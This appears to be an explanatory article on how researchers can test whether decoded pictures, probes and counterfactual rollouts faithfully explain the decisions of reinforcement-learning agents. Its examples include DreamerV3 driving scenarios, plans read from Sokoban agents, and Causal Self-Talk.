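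Even so, people want to see cases that could prove them wrong about an agent. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares a system that lets users search for videos of an agent in situations they specify with one that shows a fixed selection of clips. Three participants who saw the fixed selection became less confident in their hypotheses because they couldn't view videos that would test those hypotheses. One said that even a hundred videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute". Search helps only if a suitable recording exists. If a car has only been recorded driving behind lorries, users can't find a video of what it does on the same road without one. A counterfactual rollout could supply the missing case, but if the edit to the scene or the prediction of what follows is wrong, the user may reject a correct hypothesis.

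## How can an explanation of this kind be tested for faithfulness?

A user who sees a car drive along an imagined empty road can't tell whether the lorry really made it brake. A researcher with access to the agent can test this by checking:

- whether the edited latent state changes the action
- whether the pictured scene changes it too
- whether the details in the picture come from the latent state
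- whether the agent's preference depends on the lorry
- whether the explanation helps to predict new decisions

An explanation can pass any one of these tests and still be wrong.

### Run the agent from the edited state

The researcher removes the lorry from the latent state, runs the agent's own policy or planner, and compares the decision with the one from the unedited state. Both runs should use the same random numbers. Comparing probabilities or returns is more informative than comparing only the chosen actions. If the probability of braking falls from 90 to 60 percent, the car will still usually brake, but the edit clearly has an effect.

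The researcher should also specify in advance which action the edit ought to produce, because an edit that only damages the latent state can change the action too. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) do this with networks that solve Rubik's Cubes. They use linear probes to overwrite a network's internal representation of the cube with that of another cube equally far from being solved. They count a success only if the network's next move is good for the new cube, and they choose pairs of cubes that share no good next move. Overwriting worked more often in networks that had also been trained to predict the state of the cube, which suggests that those networks rely more on this representation.

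If the car stops braking after the edit, but not after random edits of equal size, the edit affects the decision. This doesn't show that the decision is connected to the picture, because the policy and the decoder can respond to different parts of the edit. The edit may also have changed the action directly, rather than by changing a reason for it. For example, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that inserting a single suggested action into a model's written reasoning strongly changed which action the model preferred in a grid world. A latent edit could similarly insert "accelerate" into the state, making the car speed up whether or not lorries normally affect it.

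### Show the agent the pictured scene

To test the decoded frame itself, the researcher recreates its scene in the simulator, lets the agent observe it, and checks whether the agent chooses the same action as it did from the edited latent state. If the simulator doesn't allow this, the researcher can feed the decoded frame to the encoder instead.

The agent's memory complicates this test. If the researcher replaces only the current image, the lorry remains in the history $h$, which DreamerV3's actor also uses. Suppose $m$ is 1 if the car's memory contains a lorry, $v$ is 1 if its current view does, and the car brakes whenever $0.6m + 0.4v$ is above 0.5.

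| Situation | $m$ | $v$ | $0.6m + 0.4v$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Brake |
| Edited latent state | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep going |
| Image of an empty road, old memory | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Brake |
| Empty road for several steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep going |

The picture of the empty road correctly shows what the edit changed, but testing it with the agent's old memory makes it look wrong. Clearing the memory completely would create another problem by erasing information about the car's speed. The best solution is to let the agent observe the edited scene for several steps before the decision, so that its memory matches the current image.

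The world model's own uncertainty may not reveal a conflict between memory and image. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), experimenters opened a sealed door in a maze, and the new room registered as more familiar than the rest of the maze on most measures of uncertainty from unmodified world models.

If the agent chooses the expected action in the rebuilt scene, the scene is enough to produce that decision. The test doesn't show which object in the scene matters, or whether the agent used any of the pictures that follow. Those pictures may differ from what happens in the simulator, which would make them inaccurate but not necessarily unfaithful.

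### Decode with a second decoder

A researcher can train a second decoder on the same frozen latent states, with different initial weights and preferably a different architecture, and compare the two decoders' images. If one image shows an open door and the other a closed one, either the latent state doesn't determine whether the door is open or at least one decoder is inaccurate. If both images show the same detail, it is less likely to be an artifact of one decoder.

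However, decoders trained on the same images can add the same details that the latent state doesn't contain. If the latent state doesn't record whether a door is open, but most training images show it open, two decoders that minimise squared error will both draw a mostly open door.

To catch this, the researcher can train the second decoder on images selected so that the door is open in only half of them. If the latent state doesn't record whether the door is open, the second decoder will draw an even blend of an open and a closed door. If it does, both decoders can draw the door correctly. Even then, the test shows only that the information is in the latent state, not that the planner uses it.

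### Remove what the picture highlights

This test checks the conclusion a user would draw from the pictures. For example, if the user would conclude that the cart took the detour because a door was closed, the researcher removes the information about the door from the latent state and measures how much of the preference for the detour remains.

Removing information is different from setting a number to zero. In the cart's latent state, zero means that the door is closed. Suppose the number is the probability *p* that the door is open, and that doors are open half the time. To remove the information about this particular door, the researcher should set *p* to 0.5. The detour's advantage over the door route is

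$$4 - (10p - 3) = 7 - 10p,$$

so it falls from 7 points to 2. The closed door therefore accounted for 5 of the 7 points, but the cart would have taken the detour even without that information. A test that looked only at the chosen route would have missed the effect.

If removing the information about the door greatly weakens the agent's preference, and removing an unrelated feature has much less effect, then the preference depends on that information, though it may depend on other things too. If the preference remains, the door may still have mattered, because the latent state could contain another copy of the same information.

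### Predict decisions in new situations

The researcher can also ask people, or a separate network, to predict the agent's actions in situations they haven't seen, giving the explanations to only one of two groups. The explanations must not reveal the answers, and the situations must be varied enough to make the test meaningful. For example, suppose people predict 75 percent of actions correctly with explanations and 60 percent without. If the car brakes in 80 percent of the situations, always guessing "brake" would be more accurate than either group's predictions.

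Comparing people who see explanations with people who see none is also too easy a test to pass, because extra pictures can help people for other reasons. A third group could see explanations of a different driving agent. If these help just as much, people are learning about roads in general and not about the original agent.

Better predictions show that the explanation contains information about the agent's behaviour, but not that it contains the agent's reasons. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, the best predictions came from rollouts that the agents had never consulted. The test is more informative if rival explanations predict different actions. If the car has mostly met lorries in slow traffic, it might brake because of the lorry or because of the traffic. Testing it behind a lorry on a fast road and in slow traffic without a lorry would help distinguish the two explanations.

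### A worked example: 80 edits and 50 scenes

Suppose a researcher makes 100 latent edits that should each stop a car from braking. When the policy runs from the edited states, 80 edits change the action as intended. When the researcher builds the decoded scenes in the simulator, only 50 do. (All these numbers are invented.)

Given only the totals, anywhere from 30 to 50 edits could have passed both tests, so the researcher has to record both results for each edit. If all 50 successful scenes came from the 80 successful edits, then 30 edits changed the decision but produced pictures that didn't. Someone who ran only the latent test would report a success rate of 80 percent and miss these 30 cases.

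There are several possible causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | How to test for it | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The car's memory still contains the lorry | Let the car observe the new scene for several steps | The car stops braking |
| The picture omits something the edit changed | Use a second decoder, then add what it reveals to the scene | The car stops braking |
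| The decoder invented something that makes the car brake | Train a second decoder on a different selection of images | The detail changes or disappears, and removing it from the scene stops the braking |
| The researcher built the scene incorrectly, for example with the wrong speed | Encode the decoded frames directly, with a matching history | The car stops braking with the frames but not in the simulator |
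| The edit damaged the latent state | Try random edits of equal size | They change the action about as often |
| The agent samples its actions | Repeat both tests with the same random numbers, and without any edit | The gap shrinks, or the action changes without an edit |

With an agent like DreamerV3, the researcher can check the role of memory more directly. Suppose the car keeps going from the edited latent state $(h_e, z_e)$ but brakes from the state $(h_s, z_s)$ that the encoder infers from the rebuilt scene. The researcher runs the actor on the two mixtures, $(h_e, z_s)$ and $(h_s, z_e)$. If the car keeps going with $h_e$ and brakes with $h_s$ regardless of $z$, the difference comes from the memory, $h$. Such mixtures may never occur in normal use, so this result needs support from the test with several steps of the new scene.

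Yao and colleagues use a similar method to find out how the effects of an edit persist. They return one component at a time to its unedited value and measure how much of the improvement disappears. In DreamerV3, the lasting effects travel through the recurrent memory, even though the edit doesn't change that memory directly. In DIAMOND they travel through the newest generated frame, and in STORM through both. A test that leaves out DreamerV3's memory could therefore miss most of what an edit does after the first step.

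The search in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* selects latent edits that change the policy's action, but Huber and colleagues found that agents seldom chose the intended action when given the resulting frames. The lack of motion in those frames may partly explain this.

### Plans that steer Sokoban agents

The closest evidence that a decoded plan drives behaviour comes from Sokoban. Two teams studied DRC, an agent that Chung and colleagues also used and that has no world model. Its internal state has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

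Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the agent's activations for a square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, as one would expect if it used the time to improve a plan.

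To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for an answer, $w_k$, to the numbers $g$ for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the "never" vector along the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had passed. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

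| Edited layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates for the agent's path had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors also steered the agent fairly often. Blocking the short option also helped the edits succeed. Without the "never" vectors, edits succeeded less often, especially for the agent's own path. Edits that were too strong also failed more often, probably because they pushed the internal state outside its normal range.

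In another experiment, success is less likely to be accidental. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels that the agent always fails if it has to move immediately, because it pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor it needs later. Editing the agent's plan let it solve levels of this kind. Random damage could easily make an agent take a worse route, but is much less likely to make it solve a puzzle.

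Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without training a probe. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all squares. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, represent future moves. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent plans to push a box to the right from that square. In a test on 10,000 moves, they changed channels to make the agent take a different next action.

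| What they changed | Agent took the new action |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, one value for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes and agent | 88.1% |
| Path channels for boxes only | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent only | 53.2% |
| Directions from a box probe | 82.5% |
| Directions from an agent probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels scored highest but are the least useful as explanations. They contain the move the agent is about to make, so changing them reliably changes the move without showing why the agent would make it. The path channels scored lower but are more informative because they show where the agent intends to go. The agent's own path channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, but Taufeeque and colleagues included moves where it was, which lowered the score for those channels. They attribute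 the probes' lower scores to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the action.

They also tested the network without its stored plan by erasing the path channels' previous values at each step and letting the network recompute them from the observation. This removed the memory of the plan but kept the values closer to their normal range than setting them to zero would have. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. The number of erased channels therefore can't explain most of the difference.

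The two studies provide strong evidence that plans read from DRC's internal state influence its actions. Their success rates aren't directly comparable, because Bush and colleagues counted a success only when the agent completed a whole level in the intended way, while Taufeeque and colleagues counted single moves.

### Why an image decoder is harder to test

Bush and colleagues' probe has 160 weights and gives one of five answers for each square. It can be wrong, but it can't add a convincing detail to the scene. An image decoder is far less constrained and can draw a door or a wall from what it learned about typical images.

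The probe's weights can also be used to change what the probe reads. Adding the vector for "left" to the activations at a square raises the probe's score for "left", so the same vector can be used both to produce the arrow and to intervene. An image decoder doesn't supply a vector for "no lorry", so the researcher has to find an edit by some other method, and that edit may change more than the lorry.

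Arrows are also easier to check than pictures. If an arrow points left, a user can check whether the agent pushes the box left. A picture of an empty road contains many details, and the user has to decide which of them is the explanation. Sokoban also makes checking easier, because the whole board is always visible and DRC's internal state has the same spatial layout as the board. A driving agent may have to remember a lorry that has left its view, and the agent's latent state might not have a separate place for each part of the scene.

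### Building the link into the agent

A designer can make the agent use its own predictions to choose actions, instead of testing the link between pictures and actions afterwards. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) describes a robot model that generates an imagined visual future and then computes its actions from it. After the robot acts, the method compares the imagined future with what the camera recorded and uses the difference to adjust later choices. But the part that computes the actions also receives the history of observations and actions, so the actions might still not depend on the imagined future.

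*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets a standard that would detect this. Under this standard, a prediction is useful only if it changes what the system does and the system does better than a matched one without the prediction. An explanation needs only the change in behaviour, because even a harmful prediction can explain what the robot did.

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, a 2022 paper by Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz at DeepMind, shows why feeding an explanation back to the agent isn't enough. The researchers trained agents in a virtual space with five rooms. Each of the four outer rooms contained a duck with a made-up name, and the agent had to collect the one named in its instructions. The ducks usually kept their names from one trial to the next, so the agent benefited from remembering them. A decoder turned the agent's memory into a message about which duck was in which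 room.

Roy and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of faithfulness. A message is correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour matches it, and causally faithful if changing the message changes the behaviour accordingly. An ordinary decoder can't be causally faithful, because the agent never receives its output. When they fed the message back to the agent, causal faithfulness rose only slightly above chance. The agent's memory $m_t$ already contained what was in the message $b_t$, so the agent had little reason to use the message when it updated its memory:

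$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, b_t, m_t)$$

Their solution, Causal Self-Talk, sometimes replaces the memory during training with the one from the start of the episode, $m_0$, but keeps the message:

$$m'_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, b_t, m_0)$$

The agent then has to get the ducks' locations from the message. Roy and colleagues tried three training goals for these moments: earning reward, reconstructing the full memory, and reproducing the policy the agent would have had with its full memory. When the message was a simple table of locations, all three made the message much more causally faithful, and the agents used inserted information to find the right duck. When the message was in a simple artificial language, training for reward worked best, reproducing the policy worked moderately well, and reconstructing the memory either disrupted learning or had no effect.

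This method requires labelled data for the messages. It also changes how the agent learns, so it can't explain an existing agent without further training. Training for reward requires additional experience in the environment. Because the experiments always reset the memory to the start of the episode, the message has to contain everything the agent needs. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for more complex tasks.

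The experiments also give limited evidence of faithfulness, because an inserted message was effective only when the agent's memory was erased at the same time. They show that the agent can act on the message when it has no memory to rely on, but not how much it uses the message during normal operation, when its memory contains the same information.

A designer could apply the same idea to a world model by feeding decoded pictures back to the agent and sometimes erasing its memory during training. The pictures would then have to contain everything that matters for the decision. A driving agent, for example, would need several frames or a separate speed reading, because a single frame doesn't show speed. The agent might perform worse if the pictures left anything out.
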